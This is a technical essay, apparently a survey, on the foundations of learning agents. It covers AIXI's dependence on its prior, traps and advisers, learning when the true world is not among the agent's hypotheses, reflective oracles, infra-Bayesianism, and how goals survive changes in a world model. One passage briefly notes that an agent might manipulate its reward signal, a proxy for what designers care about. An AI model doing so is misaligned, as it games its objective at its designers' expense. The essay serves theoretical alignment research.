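Suppose ε is 0.01 and the value of a policy, a discounted average of future rewards, lies between 0 and 1. The hell environment has 100 times as much weight as the usual mixture. While the agent follows the policy, the two give the same predictions, so Bayes' rule never changes this ratio. Leaving the policy would have a value of 0 in the hell environment and at most 1 under the usual mixture, so its expected value is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. The agent therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from it, even if another policy would achieve a value close to 1.

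Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns one unit for each bit it predicts correctly. If the prior favors a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will go on earning a third of a unit per step, and an agent that guesses at random will do better. AIXI fails here because it considers future rewards. If it cared only about its next reward, it would predict well, because threats to its later rewards could not influence it. The lever agent, by contrast, ignored lever two because it cared only about its next reward.

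Unlike AIXI, a pure predictor recovers from a bad prior, because it gets the same data whatever it forecasts. The new prior still gives 1/200 of its weight to the usual mixture, so by a Solomonoff-style bound, switching to the new prior can add at most ½ ln 200, or about 2.6, to an ideal predictor's total expected squared error over all time. AIXI's data depend on its actions, and it never takes the action that would correct the prior.

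Leike and Hutter also show that being the best agent on average by its own prior says little about AIXI, because any computable policy, including doing nothing, is almost the best possible under some universal prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the lowest possible value when judged by another agent's prior.

Leike and Hutter call the programming language behind the dogmatic prior unnatural, but they know of no definition of a natural one. We could require that programs in the chosen language translate easily into some reference language, but then we would have to choose the reference language. Leike and Hutter also argue that the problem is not specific to AIXI. Any Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class is broad enough to include worlds that react to what it does can, they argue, be given a dogmatic prior by reweighting its hypotheses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement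 Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes that don't include the Bayesian mixture, by pairing each environment with its own hellish copy.

### Which results survive

AIXI learns the value of its own policy even with a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter cite an earlier theorem by Hutter, which shows that while AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of the policy's value converges to the true value with probability one. Such convergence results hold despite a bad prior because they concern only situations that the agent's own behavior produces.

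Claims that compare the agent's policy with alternatives need further assumptions. Examples are that the agent is close to optimal, that its model is accurate for every action, or that it would soon do well at a new goal. For AIXI, whether these claims hold depends on the prior or on how much the agent explores.

Leike and Hutter mention an exception. In an ergodic Markov decision process, where the agent keeps returning to every state whatever its policy, the value of the Bayes-optimal policy converges to the best possible value if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. The growing horizon is necessary too. The slot machine has no traps, but an agent with a fixed discount factor may still abandon the better lever because the benefit of learning more never outweighs the immediate loss of reward.

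### Revisiting every state

The most common reply is to assume that the agent can always get back to where it was, or that somebody regularly resets it. The theorems that recover a world model from a competent agent's choices rely on the first assumption. Combined with enough exploration, this assumption solves the slot machine problem. An agent that pulled lever two 100 times would almost certainly learn whether the lever was stingy, though it would lose about 30 coins if it was.

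The assumption is false in much of the world. Kosoy gives spacecraft and surgery as examples, and Plaut and colleagues add that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash, however well it drives afterward. A developer could train the system in a simulation where crashes do no harm, but the simulation may leave out details that matter. The usual methods of exploration are also dangerous in a world with traps. Kosoy notes that learners that explore at random eventually enter every trap they encounter. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of trying a fatal action, its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is about 0.004%.

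Some theorists allow traps but change the definition of success, comparing the agent only with the best policy from the state it has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent that has entered Hell does perfectly well by this standard, because its actions there make no difference. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a Bayesian agent with added exploration that comes close to optimal behavior on average over time, whatever its prior. It can meet this standard by entering traps, and it has to take exploratory actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

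### Asking an adviser

An adviser who knows where the traps are can spare the agent from finding them by experience. In Kosoy's method, the agent can hand over any decision to the adviser and observe what the adviser does. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both the world and the adviser. The agent regards an action as safe only if the adviser might take it under every hypothesis still plausible. If the action it wants to take fails this test, the agent hands over the decision.

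In the two-world example, the adviser takes a in the first world and b in the second. Neither action passes the test at the start, so the agent asks the adviser. If the adviser takes a, this one observation lets the agent rule out the second world and continue alone, so it learns about the trap without entering it.

Kosoy proves that the method works if the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in each state. The adviser can otherwise be quite poor, and the agent can end up doing much better. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on its total regret grows by a factor of 1,000, and the number of decisions it hands over to the adviser grows only about tenfold. But the theorem covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The bound also grows roughly as the 1.5th power of the number of hypotheses, so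 it is weak when there are many of them.

Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, arguing that a real agent never meets exactly the same situation twice. Their agent asks a mentor when its situation is unlike any it has seen, and otherwise relies on what the mentor did in similar ones. Its average regret and rate of asking both approach zero, but Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor, who may be mediocre. Average regret can also fall very slowly. If describing a situation takes ten numbers, total regret over T steps can grow as T^(21/22), so a run a million times as long may not halve the average regret per step.

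Some such link between situations is necessary. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They avoid this result by assuming that the agent could learn the mentor's kind of policy in a world without catastrophes.

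A safe default action could replace the adviser in some cases. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can always do nothing and receive a reward of zero. But if every situation it meets is very different from what it knows, it has no safe way to find out when acting would be better, and its regret grows in proportion to time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes starting from a set of actions that the designers know to be safe, and using them to discover further safe actions. The agent would then have to do well only compared with policies it could safely discover, and might miss a much better one that it could find only by taking a risk.

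All these methods start with some knowledge that the agent didn't get from its own experience. In effect, the adviser or designer supplies the part of the world model that covers traps. Kosoy argues that this is a modest demand for any task people can already do, because somebody has the knowledge. It is a much larger demand for tasks that nobody has done before.

### Treating the prior as part of the agent

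The remaining reply is to accept the dependence on the prior and include it in the description of the agent. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence in this sense. For the given-model assumption, this means taking all the agent's beliefs as given, including those about actions it has never tried. A theorist who knows that the lever agent gives lever two a one-in-three chance of paying can correctly predict that it will pull lever one forever, without knowing how the agent formed that belief.

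This gives up any guarantee that the agent will do well in its actual world. It also requires facts about the agent that its record may not contain. An agent that thinks lever two has a 0.1 chance of paying out will make the same choices and the same forecasts for lever one as an agent that thinks the chance is 0.4. But if lever one's payout rate fell to 0.3, the second agent would switch and the first would not. To predict this, a researcher would have to examine the agents' internal beliefs, test the agents with other choices, or find out their initial beliefs and what they learned from.

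## When the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses

The lever agent went wrong even though one of its two hypotheses about lever two was true. An agent that is part of its world usually has no hypothesis that is exactly true, which makes its learning problem nonrealizable.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains why with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store a detailed model of all of it, and a complete model would have to include Emmy and the model in her head. AIXI resembles Alexei because it is more powerful than any environment it considers, while people and computers resemble Emmy.

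Suppose an agent's memory holds 1,000 bits, and the world consists of this memory and a pump that is either running or jammed. The world has 2^1001 possible states and the memory has only 2^1000, so the agent can't have a different memory state for each state of the world. A short program, such as a few laws of physics, might still describe the whole world exactly, but the agent would have to work out what the program implies, including the agent's own calculation. According to Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent can normally plan only with hypotheses it has enough computing power to simulate. If so, we have no reason to expect the true world to be one of them.

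### A fair coin and two false hypotheses

Suppose a learner watches a fair coin but considers only two possibilities, that heads comes up with probability 2/3 or with probability 1/3. It starts by giving them equal weight. Each head doubles the odds in favor of 2/3, and each tail halves them, so

log odds = (heads − tails) × ln 2

After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, which puts the log odds about 69 from zero, or odds of about 10^30 to one. In about 93% of runs, the learner gives one of its two false hypotheses a probability above 99.9%.

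Which hypothesis the learner favors depends on chance. If a thousand identical learners each watched their own fair coin, about half would become nearly certain of 2/3 and the rest nearly certain of 1/3. None would stay that way, because the number of heads will eventually equal the number of tails again. Each learner will keep switching between the two hypotheses forever, usually after longer and longer waits. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the failures that can occur in nonrealizable problems, along with poor calibration and arbitrarily bad estimates of averages. The coin learner is also badly calibrated, since heads comes up only half the time when it forecasts 2/3.

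One guarantee holds even when all the hypotheses are false. If we measure loss by the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, the learner's total loss is never more than ln 2, about 0.69, above that of the better of its two hypotheses. AIXI's mixture has a similar guarantee relative to every computable predictor. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest that AIXI need not assume the world is computable, only that its competitors are. But a learner with such a guarantee can still predict badly if all its hypotheses do. If one of the coin learner's hypotheses had been true, the learner's expected squared errors would have added up to at most 0.35 over all time. With the fair coin, they reach about 265 after 10,000 flips and keep growing.

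The errors lead to losses if the learner acts on them. Suppose that before each flip it can bet on heads, bet on tails, or decline. A correct bet wins 0.8 units and a wrong one loses 1 unit. A learner convinced that the probability of heads is 2/3 expects to gain 0.2 units per flip by betting on heads, but loses 0.1 on average. Over 10,000 flips it loses nearly 1,000 units, whereas it would have lost nothing by declining every bet.

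A theorist who assumes that this learner has a reasonable model has to choose between two opposite models. The choice depends on the particular flips the learner has seen, so knowing its hypothesis class, its prior and the true world isn't enough to determine which model to assume.

The example is unusual because the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth. If the learner had considered probabilities of 0.4 and 0.7 instead, it would have settled on 0.4 for good. Berk (1966) showed that a Bayesian learner's belief ends up on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) builds on this result. A theorist could often take the closest hypothesis as the given model if the learner only observes, but an agent's actions can change which hypothesis is closest.

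### How an agent's policy shapes its mistakes

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor who watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the student, and watches a second performance. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. But the instructor doesn't allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. He assumes that the second performance equals the first, plus some effect of his feedback, plus noise.

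Suppose he praises every performance above the average and criticizes every one below it. The praised performances have a mean 0.8 standard deviations above the average, and the ones that follow them have a mean equal to the average. The best fit within his hypothesis class is that praise makes students worse by 0.8 standard deviations and criticism improves them by the same amount.

He now has a reason to criticize more often. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, criticizing a good performance damages his reputation in proportion to how good it was. Suppose the damage is 1.81 units for each standard deviation above the average, and each standard deviation of improvement is worth one unit. Since criticism seems to be worth 1.6 units more than praise, he starts to criticize any performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above the average. This changes which students he praises, and so changes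 what he infers. The process settles when he praises only performances more than one standard deviation above the average, about 16% of them.

| How the instructor gives feedback | Apparent effect of praise | Apparent effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| at random | 0 | 0 |
| praises anything above average | −0.80 | +0.80 |
| praises only the top 16% | −1.53 | +0.29 |

The instructor has the same hypothesis class in each row, and unlimited data would not change the numbers. The third row is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the policy is the best one given the belief, and the belief is limited to the hypotheses that best fit the data the policy produces. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behavior of such learners converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If the truth is in the hypothesis class, the definition reduces to self-confirming equilibrium. Unlike the two tenants, the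 instructor sees the results of all his options every day, and his errors remain because no hypothesis he considers is true.

This result partly supports the given-model assumption. The equilibrium conditions don't involve the prior or the order in which the data arrived, so a theorist can leave out much of the learning process. However, the theorist has to solve for the agent's model and behavior together, rather than choosing the model first. If there are several equilibria, which one the agent reaches depends on something else, such as the prior. There may also be no resting point. Esponda and Pouzo cite an example of Nyarko's, in which a monopolist has a mistaken model of demand and no single price is optimal given the beliefs that price would produce.

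### Other agents and the grain of truth

Other agents make realizability harder to assume, because they may be as complex as the learner and may be trying to predict it. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly, see each other's moves, and act optimally on their beliefs. They proved that if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives the others' actual strategies positive probability, play will eventually look like an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy.

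To use this theorem, we need a set of strategies that contains the best replies to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes that the opponent uses some strategy from this set has a best reply in the set, so both players can be right about each other. If we add "copy the opponent's last move" to the set, the best reply is no longer in it, so each player would be using a strategy that the other had considered impossible.

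The larger set of all computable strategies fails because the best replies are in general not computable. Two AIXI agents lack a grain of truth about each other for the same reason.

Matching pennies shows a more basic obstacle. Two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both follow deterministic rules and have learned to predict each other. The first player will show the side she expects from the second, and the second will show the opposite of the side he expects from her, so one of them must be wrong.

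John Nachbar proved more general results of this kind. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate them as a conflict between four demands on a set of strategies in games like this one:

- players learn to predict each other
- each player always has a nearly best reply in the set
- the set still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions
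- for every random strategy, the set contains a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the random one gives some minimum probability

No set can meet all four conditions. According to Wyeth and colleagues, the first rich set of strategies with a grain of truth came 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues drop the last of these requirements. Their programs can query an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A query can be whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program also queries the oracle.

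A reflective oracle avoids paradoxes of self-reference because it may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether the program itself is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". A fixed answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, and neither answer is wrong. Similarly, if the players in matching pennies care almost entirely about the current round, they end up showing heads about half the time, and each can correctly predict this of the other.

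The strategies that programs can carry out with such an oracle include every computable strategy and the best replies to mixtures of them, so players can have a grain of truth about one another. If the game is also unknown, traps can prevent Bayesian players from learning to act well. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts on it for a while. Players who do this converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two of them may defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma, because constant defection is also an equilibrium.

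Wyeth and colleagues found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied one. They also showed how their solution avoids another negative result, which Foster and Young obtained by making tiny random changes to the payoffs. In matching pennies, a player has a reason to randomize only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected value, and almost any change to the payoffs makes them unequal. Foster and Young's argument allows the payoffs to be any real numbers, while Wyeth and colleagues consider only countably many games, and the oracle's free choices can make the two values exactly equal.

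No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one, with answers that eventually settle near the right values, but nobody can tell when they have settled. Kosoy also objects that there are many different reflective oracles and the theorem requires every agent to use the same one, as if somebody had designed the agents to be compatible. Wyeth and colleagues concede that this requirement is hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. A theorist who relies on the theorem is therefore assuming something about where the agents' models came from.

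### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its own actions as free choices that come from outside the world. An agent that considers itself part of the world could instead predict its actions with the same model it uses for everything else. Meulemans and colleagues want a class of universes that includes every computable universe and the universes that contain such agents. They construct one using a different oracle, which answers questions about the mixture the agents use for prediction. The oracle's answers and the mixture depend on each other, so they have to prove that a consistent oracle exists.

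This oracle never assigns an output to a program that runs forever, whereas a reflective oracle may, but the agents must all use the same prior. They can also query it only a limited number of times before each action, so they can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The shared prior strengthens Kosoy's objection about coordination. Meulemans and colleagues also extend the older reflective oracles to agents that predict themselves, and that version allows the agents to have different priors.

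Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what can happen without a special oracle. They consider a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and perceptions together using Solomonoff's method. Its actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the problem is nonrealizable. They place it in a very simple environment that returns each action to the agent as its next perception. For some sequences of actions, the agent's forecasts never converge on this rule.

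The failure may not occur in practice. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst possible sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose it. Solomonoff's prior leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. If the agent rescales its forecasts to sum to one, it learns every deterministic environment of the kind they consider, whatever actions it takes. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness.

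### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

The oracles enlarge the hypothesis class until it contains the true world. In Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can instead describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. A simple way to represent such a hypothesis is a credal set, which is a closed and convex set of probability distributions. The agent chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across the distributions in the set is highest. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) relates this approach to Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty that no single probability distribution can represent.

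We can give the coin learner three partial hypotheses. Each limits the chance of heads on every flip but lets it vary freely within those limits from one flip to the next.

| Chance of heads on each flip | Worst case if it bets on heads | Worst case if it bets on tails | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 0.6 | +0.08 | −1.00 | heads |
| between 0.4 and 0.6 | −0.28 | −0.28 | decline |
| at most 0.4 | −1.00 | +0.08 | tails |

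A fair coin satisfies the middle hypothesis. After 500 flips with about 250 heads, the learner can reject the first hypothesis, which predicts about 300 or more, and likewise the third. It then declines every bet. If it had bet on all 500 flips, it would have lost about 50 units on average, compared with nearly 1,000 for the original learner. Two learners that watch different fair coins will also almost always reach the same conclusion, so a theorist can again say what model they have.

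The result would be the same if the chance of heads varied between 0.4 and 0.6 by a rule too complicated for the learner to represent. The middle hypothesis would then be true, even though every hypothesis about a fixed bias would be false.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives a learning algorithm and a regret bound for a family of problems like this. Each action has an unknown credal set, and an adversary can choose any distribution from that set each time the agent takes the action. The paper defines regret relative to the best worst-case reward that the true partial hypothesis allows. In the coin example, that reward is zero, which the learner gets by declining.

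This standard is modest. If heads always came up with probability 0.59, betting on heads would gain about 0.06 units per flip, but the learner could meet the guarantee without ever betting on heads. Kosoy and Pathak acknowledge that competing with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis is easier than doing as well as the best hypothesis in hindsight, which a related approach in online learning requires. Narrower hypotheses would give stronger guarantees, but the learner would need more data to tell them apart, and it would be more likely that none of them was true. A hypothesis that allows everything is always true, but it guarantees only what the agent could secure in a completely hostile world.

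A partial hypothesis may also leave out whole actions. In one class of problems in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, each hypothesis recommends one action in each state and makes a prediction only about that action. For our pump, such a hypothesis might predict that flushing clears a jam with probability at least 0.7 and make no prediction about driving. An agent that accepts this hypothesis will flush, because it can't rule out that driving never works. If the hypothesis is true, the agent will clear at least about 70% of jams over a long run, even if the exact rate changes in ways the agent could never predict.

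The same idea avoids the loop in which two agents simulate each other. In matching pennies, a player who makes no assumptions about her opponent's strategy can show each side with probability one half. As long as he can't see her choice in advance, she wins half the rounds on average, whatever his strategy. She does no better against an opponent who always shows heads, unless she also considers a hypothesis that describes this habit.

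Kosoy and Pathak point out that choosing by the worst case follows from natural axioms about preferences, so it has the same kind of justification as expected utility. The agent assumes the worst only about what a hypothesis leaves unspecified. Full infra-Bayesianism generalizes credal sets by adding an offset to each probability measure. Under its update rule, new observations don't make the agent want to abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt.

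### When an approximate model is enough

Someone who takes the model as given can reply that it doesn't have to be exactly true. Altair's page already proposes an error parameter, and the coin learner's forecasts are always within 1/6 of the true probability. A theorem that allows an error of 1/6 therefore applies to the learner whichever false hypothesis it favors.

Whether that error matters depends on the decision. For the bet that wins 0.8 units, the error makes an expected loss look like a gain. But a bet on heads that wins 3 units is worth taking whenever the probability of heads is above 1/4, so the learner would take it under either hypothesis, and would be right to. In general, if an agent misjudges the value of each policy by at most δ, the policy it chooses is worth at most 2δ less than the best one. It therefore chooses the best policy if that policy is more than 2δ better than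 any other.

The harder question is how far an error in the transition table spreads to the value of a policy. Suppose every entry in an agent's table for the pump may be wrong by up to 0.05. In every such table, driving is still better while the pump runs and flushing is still better when it jams, so the agent has no regret. It also predicts its own success fairly well. Each step adds an error of at most 0.05 to the forecast of the pump's state, while the earlier error shrinks by some factor c. Over any number of steps,

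error ≤ 0.05 / (1 − c)

Under the best policy, the pump's chance of running at the next step is 0.9 if it is running now and 0.8 if it is jammed, so c is 0.1 and the error in the predicted share of running time is at most about 0.056. If the agent always drives, the chances are 0.9 and 0.2, so c is 0.7 and the error can reach 0.17. Small errors in the model do less harm when the effects of past states fade quickly.

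When damage is permanent, small errors in a model can add up over time. Suppose each flush has a 0.001 chance of breaking the valve for good, and the agent's model leaves this out. No entry in the table is wrong by more than 0.001, but the agent is certain that the valve will survive 5,000 flushes, when the true chance is less than 1%. A small average error can be just as misleading. In the password game, a model with one wrong bit in the password predicts the right result for all but two of the trillion possible passwords, yet an agent that relies on it gets no reward.

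Learning theorists can include such errors in their guarantees. In agnostic learning, the learner only has to approach the hypothesis closest to the truth. Kosoy describes regret bounds of this type for agents. One part of the bound grows more slowly than time, as in the realizable case, and the other grows in proportion to time, at a rate that depends on the distance from the true world to the nearest hypothesis. Average regret needn't approach zero, but it stays small if the nearest hypothesis is close enough. Zanette and colleagues proved a bound of this form for learners that estimate the value of actions without modeling the world.

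According to Kosoy, a Bayes-optimal agent doesn't automatically satisfy an agnostic bound, so having a good hypothesis in the class doesn't justify the assumption unless the agent also learns in a way that makes good use of it. Kosoy shows that infra-Bayesianism can express this kind of learning too. A table whose entries are all stated to be within 0.05 of the truth partially describes the world, so an infra-Bayesian learner and a theorist who assumes an approximate model may be working with very similar objects.

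In some worlds, the agent can't keep its error small. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who has to map a road that is still under construction, while the builders read the map and choose a route that proves it wrong. Similarly, someone who reads the coin learner's forecast could always turn up the side the learner considers less likely, so the learner would never give the side that comes up a probability above one half. More data or a better hypothesis class wouldn't help, because the outcome depends on the forecast. To assume even an approximate model, a theorist has to assume that the other party can't see the forecast, or that the agent's forecasts leave it free to choose at random.

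## When learning changes the concepts in which goals are stated

An agent that finds all its hypotheses inadequate may adopt a new model with different variables. Suppose an agent's model of the pump has two states, running and jammed, and its goal is to have the pump running. It then learns that the pump can deliver anything from 0 to 100 liters a minute, and adopts a model with a state for each whole number of liters. The new model predicts better, but the old goal doesn't determine whether a pump that delivers 5 liters a minute counts as running.

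Theorems about agents with a fixed model don't cover what happens when learning changes the concepts in which goals are stated. For example, Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it maximizes the expected value of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Richens and colleagues explain that the choices determine both this function and the agent's beliefs. But the function covers only outcomes that the agent can already describe.

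De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not include them at all. De Blanc expects designers to face this problem because they can write a goal by hand only in a model they understand, and an agent that could never improve on that model would not be very powerful.

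Designers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since its possible perceptions stay the same when its model changes. AIXI's goal, which is to maximize the reward it perceives, has this form. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate.

### Translating a goal from one model to another

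De Blanc's method applies to models with finitely many hidden states. Actions move the world between states and states produce observations, both with certain probabilities. The method looks for a map, φ, that gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. If, for a new state, φ assigns probability 0.7 to an old state with utility 1 and 0.3 to one with utility 0, the new state has utility 0.7.

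The map φ should depend only on how the two models behave, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from those names, φ should pair up their states exactly, and if they are nearly identical, the pairing should be nearly exact.

De Blanc finds such a map by testing how well each model can simulate the other. He translates a new state into old states with φ, applies an action in the old model, and translates the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse. He then compares this prediction with the new model's prediction. He does the same in the other direction and also compares the observations the models predict. He chooses the pair of maps with the smallest total KL divergence.

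His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four squares. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. Different runs reached different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave the following map.

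| New square | Matching old squares | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as de Blanc thinks it should.

The middle square is ambiguous because neither old square behaves like it. If φ matched it entirely to old square 3, a move right would lead to the old right end, which translates to the new right end, but the agent would actually be in new square 4. Matching the middle to old square 2 causes the same error for moves to the left. Splitting it between the two is a compromise, but not a very accurate one, because when the agent moves right from the middle, the translated prediction assigns a probability of only about 0.36 to the true result, new square 4.

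De Blanc observes that an agent can nearly recover its original information after translating it into the other model and back. This holds for the two ends of the corridor but not for the middle square. If the agent starts in the middle, the round trip puts it in square 2 with probability 0.36, in the middle with probability 0.28, and in square 4 with probability 0.355.

This didn't matter for a goal about the right end, which the agent can see. Suppose instead that the goal had been to stand in old square 3. That square was third from the left and second from the right, which are different squares in the new corridor. The map gives full utility to the square second from the right and about half to the square third from the left, although the designer may have meant the latter. Even the original goal could be read as standing three steps from the left end, since that is where the old right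 end was. De Blanc considers this reading a stretch but doesn't rule it out.

A map can also leave open how to rank new states that the old model treated as one. If φ matches every flow of at least 50 liters a minute to "running", the agent has no reason to prefer 100 liters to 50. A utility that rises with the flow might suit the designer better and could have the same average over those states.

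In an online discussion of Peter de Blanc's paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, one commenter argued that choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems that it was too early to look for algorithms. Another objected that de Blanc hadn't justified using KL divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

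The evidence for a new model can often help an agent translate its goal from the old model, so it may not have to rely on the two models alone. The pump agent may have flow readings from times when it considered the pump running, which would help settle whether 5 liters a minute is enough. But then the meaning of the goal depends on what the agent happened to observe, which is part of the learning process that the given-model assumption leaves out.

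De Blanc also suggests that, before turning the agent on, its designers translate the goal into every model the agent might adopt. The goal would then be a single function covering all of these models, and theorems about a fixed model would apply again. The designers would have to list the possible models in advance, so this wouldn't help with a concept they hadn't foreseen.

### Goals about things the agent never observes

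Goals about perceptions keep their meaning when the agent's model changes, but many goals are about something else. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of an agent that cares how many people suffer from malaria. Kosoy's 2019 essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to fight malaria in Africa, though she may never see the result. AIXI and standard reinforcement learning cannot express such goals, and Kosoy calls this the problem of value ontology.

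We could replace the hidden quantity with its expected value, given everything the agent has observed. To see what this would lose, suppose an agent funds one of two clinics each month. Only one clinic's treatment works, the first's in one possible world and the second's in the other, and funding that clinic for a month cures one patient. The agent considers the two worlds equally likely and never hears what happened to the patients.

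The agent expects to cure half a patient a month whichever clinic it funds, so every policy is optimal by the translated goal and the agent's regret is zero. But if it funds the first clinic for 100 months and only the second one's treatment works, it cures nobody when it could have cured 100 people. Taking the expected value preserves the agent's expected utility but averages over the possible worlds, while a frequentist guarantee has to hold in the actual world. No learning algorithm could do better, because the agent gets no evidence about which treatment works.

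Kosoy adds that the translated goal may lack the simple structure that makes learning feasible. The translation also makes agents with different senses hard to compare. Suppose two agents both want fewer people to have malaria, but one reads clinic reports and the other counts mosquitoes in photographs. After the translation, the first agent's goal is a function of reports and the second's a function of photographs. To show that they want the same thing, we would need a prior that covers reports, photographs and patients together, and Kosoy argues that no natural one exists. This is a serious gap in a theory meant to show when an AI's goals match a person's.

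In a 2019 essay, Kosoy proposes rewards that have a value in every model. She describes a state of the world by the probability of each observation after each sequence of actions. Two states with the same probabilities must have the same reward, and a state that behaves like a coin toss between two others must have the average of their rewards. Any model that predicts observations supplies these probabilities, so the reward stays defined when the model changes. Kosoy doubts that de Blanc's map would produce a reward that obeys these rules.

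She also proves that if such a reward varies continuously with the probabilities, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but it has to weigh some to learn which metal is heavier. Kosoy gives a regret bound for an agent that stops regularly to run its experiment, provided the experiment doesn't take too long on average.

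This excludes the clinic goal unless the agent has some way to check on the patients. It also causes difficulty for a bodyguard robot that should sacrifice itself to save someone, because the robot can't observe afterward whether it succeeded. And since states are defined in terms of the agent's own actions and observations, two agents with different senses still have no common measure.

### Concepts that every good model contains

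Someone who takes the world model as given can try to solve these problems without a theory of learning. If the goal uses only concepts that any adequate model must contain, it can still be stated in a new model, however the agent learned that model.

The corridor agent could have used a model with only three states: left end, inside, and right end. In this model, moving right from inside leads either to the right end or to somewhere else inside, with no probabilities specified. Every corridor with at least three squares fits this description, so "stand at the right end" has a clear meaning in all of them. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes something similar, in which the ontology of the goal leaves much of the world's behavior open and each detailed hypothesis comes with a map back to that ontology. Kosoy would like such an ontology to be compatible with anything the agent could observe,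 since the world may not fit the terms in which a goal was stated. The three-state model doesn't meet that standard, because it would fail if moving right from the right end led back to the left end.

The theorem on natural latents gives a more general condition. Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to scientific theories. If the theorem's two assumptions hold, a natural latent of an old theory is a function of the hidden variables in the theory that replaces it. Temperature is a natural latent, so the theorem can help de Blanc's agent. The agent's quantum model may not include classical atoms, but if it explains why separate regions of a gas give the same temperature reading, it must determine the temperature, and the agent can then keep its goal.

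Wentworth and Lorell also expect natural latents where one feature of a system lasts while the others fade. Over ten steps, an intact valve almost certainly stays intact and a broken one stays broken, but whether the pump is running at the start has almost no effect on whether it is running at the end. A model that explains how the pump's starting condition relates to its final one therefore has to record whether the valve is broken. A goal of keeping the valve intact should survive a switch to any such model.

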